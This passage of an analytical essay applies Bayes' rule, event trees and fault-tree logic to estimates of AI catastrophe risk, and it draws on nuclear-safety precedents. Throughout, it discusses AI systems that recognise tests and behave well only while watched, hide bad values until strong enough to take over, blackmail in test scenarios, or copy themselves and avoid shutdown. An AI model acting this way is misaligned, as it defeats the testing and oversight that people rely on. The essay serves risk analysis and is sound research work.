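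S.K.'s line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, argues that no existing model can take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. On this view, today's good behaviour is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could win. S.K. adds that current models can probably tell when someone is testing them. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that some of the case for AI risk has to be logical rather than empirical, because the relevant behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. The reader also complains that people dismiss the behaviour as artificial when researchers produce it in a laboratory.

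These replies explain why there might be little evidence yet, but they don't supply any. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reply to Barnett and colleagues, largely accepts their complaint that however well current models behave, a pessimist can say that future systems will be different or that the models are only pretending. But it finds a similar problem among sceptics, who disagree with one another about why AI will be safe and mostly share a general expectation that developers will test and fix it, as they have with other technologies. The author thinks that many people's estimates of the risk mainly reflect the views they started with.

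If optimists and pessimists both expect weak systems to behave well, then that behaviour can't show which side is right about strong ones. But pessimists can use this defence only if they really did expect good behaviour. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easy it would be to make today's language models friendly, and later claimed that their theory had always allowed for it.

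### What a test result can do

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, can be used to check whether someone is treating evidence fairly. It determines how far to change the estimated probability of a claim after an observation, based on how likely the observation would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose that 30% of the systems a company might launch are dangerously misaligned, and that the company has a test that 60% of misaligned systems and 90% of aligned systems pass. Out of 1,000 systems, 300 are misaligned, and 180 of those pass. Of the 700 aligned systems, 630 pass. So about 22% of the systems that pass are misaligned (180 of 810), compared with about 63% of those that fail (120 of 190).

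A pass therefore lowers the probability of misalignment from 30% to 22%, and a fail raises it to 63%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two new estimates must average to the original 30% (81% of 22% plus 19% of 63%), so they can't both be higher than it. Someone who becomes more worried when a system fails a test must become at least slightly less worried when it passes.

The change after a pass can be very small, however. The table compares this test with two others, each starting from 30%.

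| Test | Misaligned systems that pass | Aligned systems that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 90% | 22% | 63% |
| Weak | 88% | 90% | 29.5% | 34% |
| One-sided | 90% | 99.9% | 28% | 98% |

With the weak test, misaligned systems pass almost as often as aligned ones, so you learn little from either result. Someone who dismisses a pass for this reason can't then treat a fail as proof of danger. With the one-sided test, most misaligned systems pass but aligned systems almost never fail, so you learn little from a pass and a great deal from a fail. Similarly, if you search only the kitchen for a burglar, finding nobody is slightly reassuring, but finding one proves that a burglar is in the house.

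Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the evidence would be fair if the bad behaviour on their list were like failing the one-sided test. That depends on how often a system with no dangerous aims would behave the same way. If an aligned model would also resort to blackmail in a sufficiently artificial scenario, the blackmail is weak evidence of misalignment. Barnett and colleagues make this kind of argument when they claim that the behaviour is human, though human motives could also be dangerous in a system much more capable than people.

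The rule also applies to the millions of daily users that Barnett and colleagues cite. If a misaligned system had an independent 40% chance of failing each test, and an aligned one a 10% chance, ten passes in a row would bring the probability of misalignment below 1%. But if some misaligned systems pass the first test because they recognise tests, or because they would misbehave only with a real chance of gaining power, they will pass the next nine for the same reason. A million friendly conversations may then provide far less evidence than a million independent tests.

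The calculation so far covers only whether a system is misaligned, but whether it does harm also depends on whether the company launches it. If the company launches every system that passes the moderate test, a system that passes has a 22% chance of being both misaligned and launched. If the company also launches one in ten of the systems that fail, a failed system has only about a 6% chance of being both, because the company usually heeds the result. If it launches half of the failed systems, the chance is about 32%.

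The two test results are equally worrying if the company launches about 35% of the systems that fail. Someone who expected that rate could hold both claims without contradiction and keep the same estimate of the chance of a dangerous launch, whichever result came back. But this depends on an assumption about how companies respond to failed tests, which people can check by watching what companies do.

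### What people say would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study in April and May 2023 that bears on whether real people's estimates respond to evidence. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. For eight weeks the two sides discussed the risk and looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

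The two groups barely persuaded each other. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But they did find evidence that mattered to both. The question that did most to narrow the gap was whether a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

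The median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance of such a finding and would respond by raising their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, put the risk at 22.9%, which would rise to 30.5% after such a finding and fall to 19.4% without one. The researchers calculated the lower figure from Yael's other answers, using the same averaging as in the test example. Yael's estimate is therefore not strictly unfalsifiable, since the absence of such a finding would lower it, though not by much. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

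The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news overall. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time, and one expected both effects and couldn't say which would be larger. The group's forecasts were also mixed on escalating warning shots, in which AI systems kill people in separate incidents of increasing size. In quick forecasts, the median risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In longer forecasts on a similar question, the corresponding medians were 17% and 23%. These medians are unreliable because the group had only 11 people, but they suggest that the participants had no settled view on whether people would heed a disaster.

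Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern made it seem more likely that countries would coordinate to slow or stop AI research. That participant evidently didn't think people would ignore warnings whatever happened.

Apart from the METR question, the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics would worry more if AI deliberately swayed an election, or if a developer had to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power. The concerned group's median would fall to 2% if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, but the sceptics' median wouldn't change. Of the questions that will be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned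 group would be much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and the sceptics would be more worried if superforecasters raised theirs. Answers like these make an estimate falsifiable only if the people each group trusts are responding to evidence about AI.

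## How should the probabilities of the two routes be combined?

A single launch can't happen by both routes, so their combined probability for one launch is the sum of the chances of deployment by each route, and most mistakes come from adding the wrong numbers.

### One dangerous system

Suppose companies are deciding whether to deploy 100 dangerously misaligned systems. They fail to recognise the misalignment in 50 of them and deploy 45 of those. They recognise it in the other 50 and deploy 15 of those anyway.

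| | Deployed | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment unrecognised | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Misalignment recognised | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Risk analysts would draw this as an event tree, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a map of the outcomes that could follow a single starting event. The starting event here is that a company has a dangerous system. The tree branches first on whether the company recognises the danger, and then on whether it deploys the system.

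Three probabilities settle the result. Let *h* be the chance that the misalignment is unrecognised, *a* the chance of deployment if it is unrecognised, and *b* the chance of deployment if it is recognised. In the table, h = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Then

P(deployed) = h·a + (1 − h)·b = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

We can multiply h by a even if the two are related, because a is already the chance of deployment *given* that nobody recognised the problem. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) does the same for a fuel explosion, multiplying the chance of a leak, the chance that a leak is big enough to explode, and the chance that a leak that big ignites.

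The result is a weighted average of a and b, so with these values the chance of deployment lies between 0.3 and 0.9 whatever h is. Raising h by 10 percentage points raises the chance of deployment by 6 percentage points, which is 10% of the gap between a and b.

The more likely misalignment is to stay hidden, the less ignored warnings can add to the risk estimate. If h rises to 0.9, hidden misalignment contributes 0.81 and ignored warnings only 0.03. Even if companies deployed every system they knew to be dangerous, ignored warnings could contribute at most 0.10, because companies would recognise the danger in only one dangerous system in ten.

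The reverse happens when testing improves. Suppose better tests cut h from 0.5 to 0.2 and companies otherwise behave as before. Hidden misalignment now contributes 0.18 and ignored warnings 0.24, so the total falls from 0.60 to 0.42, even though the part due to ignored warnings has grown. Even perfect tests would only bring the total down to b, or 0.3. If a and b were equal, better tests would not change the total, because companies would be as likely to deploy a system they knew was dangerous as one they thought was safe.

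The value of h also differs from the share of dangerous deployments due to hidden misalignment. In the table, companies miss the danger in half of the systems, but those systems make up 45 of the 60 they deploy, or three quarters.

### Three wrong sums

Adding a and b gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, which can't be a probability. The two rates apply to different groups of systems. Similarly, if 90% of one school class passes an exam and 30% of another does, adding the percentages doesn't give the share of all pupils who passed.

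Treating a and b as independent chances instead makes the chance of escaping both 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the chance of deployment is 0.93. This is still too high, because the answer should be an average of a and b, and an average can't be higher than both. The calculation would suit a system that faced two separate decisions, one by people who didn't know about the danger and, if they held back, another by people who did. Repeated decisions like that matter over a longer period, but there is only one decision here.

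A third mistake is to use the right numbers, 0.45 and 0.15, but treat the two routes as independent. That gives 1 − 0.55 × 0.85, or about 0.53. This is too low because it subtracts roughly 0.07 for launches that happen by both routes, and there are none.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities should be added in full, so the two-route argument does not inflate the risk just by adding them. A forum post by TFD, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, makes the general point that this kind of sum goes wrong only if someone overestimates the parts. With many parts, small overestimates can add up to a large one. If ten exclusive routes each have a 4% chance, the total is 40%, but someone who puts each at 7% gets 70%.

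TFD calls this the reverse of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone multiplies many slightly underestimated probabilities and gets a tiny number. It adds that people rarely write out such sums and are more likely to say that a case is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

The deployment step has only two routes, so small errors have less opportunity to build up. But one part is easy to overestimate, because people can confuse how often a situation arises with how often it leads to deployment. In a NASA engineering example, two amplifiers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but in nine out of ten failures of one amplifier, the other keeps the system going. Counting only the failures that would bring down the system by themselves gives a 2 in 10,000 chance of system failure, a tenth of the result from adding the two amplifiers' chances of failing.

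The equivalent mistake with AI would be to add h to 1 − h, which always gives 100%, whatever companies do.

### Using two values of h

Mistakes with h are easier to make, especially in a long argument. Suppose a writer starts with hidden misalignment, arguing that tests are poor and that capable systems could deceive the people running them. The writer puts h at 0.7, so this route contributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Some pages later, the writer turns to ignored warnings, arguing that there will be plenty of alarming evidence and that companies will override it. The writer now supposes that companies recognise the danger in 60% of cases, which makes h 0.4 instead of 0.7, so this route contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The total is 0.81.

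Using 0.7 throughout would have given 0.72, and using 0.4 would have given 0.54. The writer has in effect divided 100 systems into 70 whose danger is missed and 60 whose danger is seen. Each half of the argument may be reasonable on its own, and 0.81 lies between a and b, so the answer doesn't look wrong. Checking that the two shares add up to 100% would catch the mistake.

The size of the error depends on which value of h was right. If it was 0.7, the writer has counted 30 too many recognised systems, and the estimate is too high by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it was 0.4, the writer has counted 30 too many unrecognised systems, and the estimate is too high by 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The mistake can also lower an estimate. A writer who used 0.4 for hidden misalignment and 0.7 for ignored warnings would get 0.45, which is below either consistent answer. But someone arguing for a high risk has more reason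 to make the mistake that raises the estimate, since each route sounds more convincing with the value of h that favours it.

Uncertainty about h does not justify using two values for it. If 0.7 and 0.4 seem equally likely, and a and b would be the same in both cases, the right estimate is the average of 0.72 and 0.54, which is 0.63.

The value of h can differ between systems. For example, someone might set h at 0.4 for today's fairly clumsy systems and 0.7 for later ones that are better at concealment. Each group then needs its own complete calculation, which gives a dangerous system a 54% chance of being deployed in the first group and 72% in the second. Adding the later group's figure for hidden misalignment to the earlier group's figure for ignored warnings would give a total that applies to neither group.

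The value of h can also shift because nobody has defined "recognised". Suppose that in 10 of the table's 50 recognised cases the evidence was ambiguous, as with the model that tried to escape in 3 out of 100 test runs, and that companies deployed 7 of these 10. If a stricter standard counts all 10 as unrecognised, there are 60 unrecognised systems, of which companies deployed 52, and 40 recognised ones, of which they deployed 8. So h rises to 0.6, a falls to about 0.87 and b falls to 0.2. The total number deployed is still 60, because no company has done anything differently.

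If the writer instead uses the strict standard to count hidden misalignment and the loose one to count ignored warnings, the total becomes 52 + 15 = 67, which counts seven launches twice. NASA warns engineers about the same mistake. If one component failure appears under two names beneath an "or" gate, they will count it twice, so they should agree on the names before they start.

### When both routes can happen

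Over many systems and many years, one company could deploy a dangerous system unknowingly and another could do it knowingly. Call these events A and B. They are no longer mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities counts some possible futures twice. The correction, known as *inclusion–exclusion*, is to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose A has a probability of 0.5 and B has a probability of 0.4. If they could never both happen, the chance of at least one would be 0.9. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the chance of at least one would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If B happened only when A did, B would add nothing, and the chance of at least one would be 0.5.

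The probability of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum, capped at 1. Here it must be between 0.5 and 0.9. Two people could therefore agree exactly on how likely each failure is and still disagree by up to 40 percentage points about the probability that at least one will happen.

Engineers often just add the probabilities. NASA points out that the sum never understates the risk, and that it is very accurate when the events are independent and each has a probability below about 0.1. If two such events have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the sum is 0.03 and the exact answer is 0.0298. But people who worry about AI often give much higher probabilities. At 0.5 and 0.4, the sum is 0.9, while the exact answer is 0.7 if the events are independent. An overestimate may be acceptable when the aim is to build a safer rocket, but it is a poor way to settle a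 disagreement about how large a risk is.

A safer method is to divide the possible futures into groups that don't overlap. In the independent case, there is a 0.3 chance that companies deploy dangerous systems only unknowingly, a 0.2 chance that they do so only knowingly, and a 0.2 chance that they do both. These add up to 0.7, the chance that companies deploy a dangerous system at all. Leaving out the last group would give 0.5, which is too low because it counts only the futures in which exactly one of the two routes occurs.

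### Separate outcomes with shared causes

Mutually exclusive outcomes can still have causes in common. Sienicki and Sienicki make this distinction in their October 2026 paper, though they apply it to how a catastrophe ends rather than to deployment. They consider human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence. They divide the futures in which at least one of these happens into two branches, one with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one without. People might lose influence without a catastrophe by gradually handing over more decisions.

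The probability of the first branch is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to a permanent outcome. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 25% chance that it becomes permanent give 5%. If the branch without a catastrophe has a probability of 3%, the total is 8%. The calculation has the same form as the rule for h, a and b, and it doesn't assume independence.

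Sienicki and Sienicki give separate schematic scores to four mechanisms behind these outcomes: autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competition. They say that these mechanisms are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. A single disaster could involve all four. They leave open how to combine the scores, because that would require compatible scores and an account of how the mechanisms overlap. Adding the mechanism scores could therefore count the same disaster several times, although it is correct to add the two branches.

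Competition between companies might both hide misalignment and make warnings easier to ignore, but each dangerous deployment still belongs to one route. Adding competition as a third route would count some deployments twice, because the first two routes already include them.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a safety measure can make a conditional probability look worse while reducing the overall risk. If it mostly prevents the catastrophes that people could have recovered from, the ones that remain will be harder to recover from on average. Tests could have a similar effect. Suppose a new test reveals the danger in 20 of the 50 systems that companies had missed. The signs are subtle, so companies still launch 12 of those 20, instead of 18. The table then changes as follows.

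| | Before the new test | After the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised systems deployed | 45 of 50 | 27 of 30 |
| Recognised systems deployed | 15 of 50 | 27 of 70 |
| All dangerous systems deployed | 60 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

Companies treat the original 50 recognised systems exactly as before and deploy fewer dangerous systems overall. But they now deploy 39% of the systems they know to be dangerous, up from 30%, which a critic could misread as evidence that they have become more reckless. So you can't judge a change in b without also looking at h.

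### Trees of "and" and "or"

Real arguments for catastrophe combine conjunctions and disjunctions. A disaster might need A and B together, or C by itself. The forum's short entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six-premise argument as an example of a conjunction and one by Nate Soares as an example of a disjunction, and calls both kinds of model simplifications. In Carlsmith's argument, the two routes are alternatives within the deployment step, which is one part of a larger conjunction. If the other parts have a combined probability of 0.2, a deployment probability of 0.6 gives 0.12 for the whole argument. Mistakenly raising the deployment probability from 0.54 to 0.81 would raise the final figure by half, whatever the probability of the other parts.

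A *fault tree* is a diagram that works backwards from a disaster through the failures that could produce it. The failures are joined by "and" gates, which require every failure below them, and "or" gates, which require only one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early fault tree for AI. Its scenario begins with an AI that can improve itself repeatedly until it far surpasses humans.

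At the top of their tree, catastrophe requires six things. Such an AI must be possible, someone must build it, and attempts to contain it must fail. Human attempts to give it safe goals must also fail, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting dangerously. The "or" gates are lower down. For example, a particular method of making its goals safe can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the code has an error, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason.

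This tree classifies failures by what went wrong with the safety measures, not by the two routes to deployment, so it can't be used to work out h. A wrong theory or an unnoticed coding error would usually mean hidden misalignment, but developers who make no attempt at safety might not know about the danger, or might know and not care. Barrett and Baum also say that a project might not try to contain a superintelligence because its developers are unable to, think it wouldn't work, or want the AI to gain power.

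Barrett and Baum were unsure whether some gates should be "and" or "or", so they labelled them "AND/OR?". One of these covers two sets of safety measures, those taken before the AI starts improving itself and those taken while it does so. If either set is enough to make the AI safe, its goals are unsafe only if both fail, which is an "and" gate. If both sets are necessary, one failure is enough, which is an "or" gate. Suppose each set has an independent 40% chance of failing. The chance of unsafe goals is then 16% with an "and" gate and 64% with an "or" gate, so the choice of gate can matter more than small changes to the probabilities. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each type of gate. If the two are equally likely, the chance of unsafe goals is 40%.

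It is easy to choose wrongly between "and" and "or". Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they say the AI gains a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. The "and" is right by their own definition of containment, since stopping the AI at either stage would be enough.

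Evaluation and governance, two of the barriers in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, raise a similar choice. Suppose governance can stop a dangerous system only after evaluation has revealed the danger, so companies deploy every system that evaluation misses. Failure of either barrier is then enough for deployment, which makes this an "or" gate. Here a is 1, and with h = 0.5 and b = 0.3 the chance of deployment is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Suppose instead that companies always hold back a system once they recognise the danger, and that governance also blocks 70% of the systems that evaluation misses, perhaps because regulators demand positive proof of safety. Both barriers then have to fail, which makes this an "and" gate. With b = 0, a = 0.3 and h still 0.5, the chance of deployment is 0.15.

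The weighted average covers both cases and everything in between. It also shows that describing the two routes as alternatives means assuming that almost nothing will stop a system that looks safe.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, but the follow-up paper *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) gave some. It used the tree to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who disagreed about hidden misalignment, among other things. Bostrom thought that an AI with bad values might pretend to have good ones until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thought it would give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is difficult.

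Baum and colleagues supposed that containment would have a 60% chance of failing if Bostrom was right and a 50% chance if Goertzel was. They found Goertzel more convincing on this point and gave him 90% of the weight, which makes the chance of failure 51%. This is again a weighted average, so the weights must add up to 100%. If they had weighted each argument separately, giving Bostrom 70% and Goertzel 60%, they would have got 72%, which is higher than both estimates.

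They did the same for whether humans could give an AI good values and whether it might develop them by itself. Multiplying the three averages gave about a 25% chance of catastrophe, compared with 51% using only Bostrom's views and 10% using only Goertzel's. Baum and colleagues stress that the inputs were rough illustrations and say that 25% is probably too high, partly because they set the other three conditions in the tree to 100% for convenience. It could be too high by several orders of magnitude, because a single very low input would make the product very low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that methods for choosing such numbers are still limited, and that researchers usually express their uncertainty by discussing several scenarios rather than by calculating with it.

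Multiplying the averages also treats the experts' disagreements as independent. Baum and colleagues got 26% by giving the two experts equal weight, which assumes that whether Bostrom is right about deception has no bearing on whether he is right about values. If instead one expert is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be that one, the answer is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%. The answer changes because the probabilities now rise and fall together, although each individual probability is the same.

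## What makes the two routes rise and fall together?

A company in a hurry will probably test its AI system less, so it will miss more problems. It will also be more willing to launch despite the problems it does find. Hurry makes both routes more likely, so it is a *common cause*, a factor that changes the probability of several failures at once. Ignoring common causes can make a risk estimate too high or too low, depending on how the failures combine.

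### Causes that affect both routes

Competition is the most obvious common cause. Carlsmith points out that effort spent on safety slows capability work, so a developer afraid of losing its lead has a reason to cut testing short. Shorter testing raises h, the chance that misalignment goes unrecognised. The same fear makes a known risk look more acceptable, which raises b, the chance of deployment once the danger is recognised.

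Greater capability can also affect both routes. A more capable system is better at working out what testers are looking for and is worth more to whoever deploys it. But people's ability to detect bad behaviour may improve too, partly with help from other AI systems, so h rises only if concealment improves faster than detection. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to evaluate and control them. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

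Fast progress makes matters worse in two ways. It gives people less time to learn from the failures of one generation of systems before the next arrives. It also makes a lead of a few months more valuable, because systems a few months ahead are then much more capable. So developers understand their systems less well when being first is most valuable.

Good testing lowers h, and it may lower b too, because a clear result is harder to explain away than an ambiguous one. Regulation can lower both by requiring tests and making companies act on the results. But a badly designed rule could move h and b in opposite directions. For example, a law that punishes only companies that *knowingly* launch dangerous systems would give companies a reason to test less. In the earlier example of a single decision, h was 0.5, a was 0.9 and b was 0.3, so the chance of deployment was 0.60. If the law cuts b to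 0.1 but reduced testing raises h to 0.7, the chance rises to 0.66.

### Two equally likely worlds

Suppose AI companies are equally likely to be racing one another or working in calmer conditions when they have to decide about a dangerous system. If they are racing, they miss more cases of misalignment and deploy a larger share of the systems in which they do find it.

| | Racing | Calm |
|---|---|---|
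| Chance that misalignment is unrecognised (h) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of deployment if unrecognised (a) | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Chance of deployment if recognised (b) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Contribution of hidden misalignment | 0.665 | 0.24 |
| Contribution of ignored warnings | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Total chance of deployment | 0.845 | 0.31 |

Both routes contribute more in the racing world. A higher h leaves fewer recognised systems for companies to deploy knowingly, but the sixfold rise in b outweighs that here.

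The overall chance of deployment is the average of 0.845 and 0.31, or about 0.58. Averaging the inputs first (h = 0.5, a = 0.875 and b = 0.35) gives about 0.61, which is slightly too high.

The error comes mostly from ignored warnings. Averaging the inputs applies a 35% deployment rate to half of all dangerous systems, which gives a contribution of 0.175. But companies deploy recognised systems at the higher rate in the world where they recognise fewer of them, so the true contribution is the average of 0.18 and 0.07, or 0.125. For hidden misalignment the error goes the other way and is smaller, because h and a are both high in the same world.

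An error of three or four percentage points hardly matters when the inputs are guesses. The gap between 0.31 and 0.845 matters much more, because finding out which world we are in would change the estimate a great deal. With these numbers, halving the chance of a race lowers the total to 0.44, and halving h in both worlds lowers it to 0.46. Someone who left competition out of the calculation might put all their effort into better tests and overlook another way to reduce the risk by about as much.

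The common cause also makes each route evidence about the other. Suppose a company knowingly deploys a dangerous system. This is more likely in the racing world (18%) than in the calm one (7%), so the chance that the companies are racing rises from 50% to 72%. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the company will deploy its next dangerous system without recognising the danger rises from about 45% to 55%. So although one launch can't happen by both routes, a reckless launch is a reason to worry that the same company is also missing dangers.

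### One rule instead of two routes

Carlsmith's account of how developers decide doesn't separate the two routes. In a simple version of it, a company deploys a system if the danger it perceives is below the danger it will tolerate. Hidden misalignment makes the company perceive too little danger, and recklessness makes it tolerate too much.

In a hypothetical group of systems, all are dangerous, but the danger looks slight to their developers in 50% of cases, ambiguous in 30% and clear in 20%. Companies differ in how much apparent danger they will tolerate. Nearly all would deploy a system whose danger looks slight, half would deploy an ambiguous one, and a few would deploy one that is clearly dangerous. The table shows the result, and how it changes if better testing moves some systems from "slight" to "clear".

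| How the danger looks | Chance of deployment | Share of systems now | Share with better testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clear | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total chance of deployment | | 0.645 | 0.475 |

Without better testing, the total is 0.475 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.645. The ambiguous cases make up nearly a quarter of it, and the graded rule doesn't require anyone to decide which route they belong to.

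Better testing lowers the total by 17 percentage points, but only because most companies hold back when the danger is clear. If competition makes companies more tolerant of danger, so that the three chances of deployment become 0.98, 0.8 and 0.4, the total is 0.81 without better testing and about 0.69 with it. The same improvement in testing then lowers the total by less than 12 points.

A drawback of the single rule is that a total of 0.645 could come from either poor tests or high tolerance. These need different remedies, so we still have to estimate both. Since motives can affect beliefs, competition may also change how dangerous the AI looks to the company, as well as how much danger the company accepts. If it does, an estimate that adjusts only the tolerance would be too low.

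### When the warnings come first

Many people who expect misalignment to be hidden in powerful systems also expect weaker systems to misbehave openly first. If they are right, a later hidden failure also requires that any earlier warnings did not lead people to prevent it.

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance of an early warning and a 0.5 chance that people respond to it well enough to prevent a dangerous deployment later. The chance that they prevent one this way is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the remaining 0.6 of cases, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a company later deploys a dangerous system whose misalignment it hasn't recognised. The overall chance of such a deployment is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Leaving out the early warnings would give an estimate of 0.6.

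Ignored warnings add to the risk estimate for a single decision, but including them lowers the estimate when they are a condition for a later disaster. An argument that people will shrug off early incidents and then fail to notice the danger in a stronger system describes one path with two steps, so the probabilities of the steps should be multiplied.

The second probability has to take the first step into account, though. If people have already ignored a serious warning, it is more likely that companies are racing or regulators are weak. Suppose the chance of the later deployment is 0.8 after an ignored warning, but still 0.6 if there was no warning. The total is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Carlsmith warns that in arguments with many steps, people may treat the later steps as less related to the earlier ones than they are, because it is hard to imagine properly that the earlier ones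 have come true.

The 0.5 chance of an adequate response also depends on timing. Carlsmith would prefer warnings to come early, while systems are easier to control and researchers have time to understand what went wrong. If very capable systems arrive soon after the first serious incident, a response that would have been adequate over ten years may not be over one. Some responses, such as recalling a product, are quick but don't solve the underlying problem. So fast progress can make an ignored warning more likely even if nobody becomes more reckless.

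### Ten decisions

Small risks can add up over many decisions. Suppose companies make ten deployment decisions, each with a 5% chance of putting a dangerous system into use. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none goes wrong is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one dangerous deployment.

Now suppose the decisions share a common cause. Half of the possible worlds are careless, with a 9% risk in each decision, and half are careful, with a 1% risk, so the average risk per decision is still 5%. The chance of at least one dangerous deployment is 61% in the careless worlds and just under 10% in the careful ones, which averages to 35%. In the extreme case, all ten decisions go wrong together or none does, and the chance of at least one failure is only 5%.

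The expected number of dangerous deployments is 0.5 in each of the three cases. The common cause concentrates the failures in fewer worlds, so more worlds have none, but the worlds that do have failures have more of them on average. Whether this is better depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. The table also shows the chance of at least three failures.

| How the ten decisions are related | At least one dangerous deployment | At least three |
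|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 1% |
| Half the worlds careless, half careful | 35% | 3% |
| All go wrong together or none does | 5% | 5% |

If one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, treating the decisions as independent overstates the risk. But Carlsmith also allows for a catastrophe that many uncoordinated systems cause together, when none would be enough alone. If three are needed, treating the decisions as independent gives less than a quarter of the risk in the extreme case. So whether a common cause raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on how many dangerous systems the catastrophe requires.

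Several things could make AI deployments succeed or fail together. Carlsmith mentions the difficulty of alignment. If alignment is easy, even fairly careless developers will mostly build safe systems, and if it is very hard, even careful ones may fail. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions may come to rely on the same models and infrastructure, in which case one fault could appear in many places at once.

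Differences between developers have the opposite effect. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and pay too much. If several companies could deploy similar systems, the first to do so may be the one that most underestimates the danger, so the average developer's caution is a poor guide to what will happen.

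### What nuclear engineers learned about common causes

Nuclear engineers ran into these problems half a century ago. They wanted to know how likely a reactor core was to melt, but this had never happened in a commercial reactor, so they had to estimate it from the failure rates of the parts. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results of a three-year project in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which included an appendix on failures with a shared cause. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) published an outside review in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

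Reactors rely on several safeguards, so an accident happens only if all of them fail. If an accident needs three independent faults, each with a 1 in 100 chance, its probability is one in a million. Lewis and colleagues point out that this arrangement also lets engineers learn from partial failures. In 10,000 trials, each fault would occur about 100 times and each pair of faults about once, but the chance of a full accident would be only 1%. However, a common cause can produce all three faults at once, with few or no partial failures beforehand. The same could be true of AI safeguards, in which case a long run without near misses would be less reassuring than it seems.

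In March 1975, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had broken cable-separation rules meant to stop one fire from disabling both a system and its backup. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves also failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours because they shared an air supply that ran out. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

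The *Reactor Safety Study* calculated a 63% chance that those last four valves would have failed sooner. It treated the time of failure as random, although the valves had stopped for a definite reason. Lewis and colleagues replied that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next. A formula for random failures is useful only after someone has investigated what makes the parts fail.

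The reviewers' sharpest criticism concerned three neighbouring control rods, which operators use to shut a reactor down. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. The study also considered a common-cause model, in which one failure in a hundred disables all three rods, and the chance rises to one in a million. To combine the two results, the study multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

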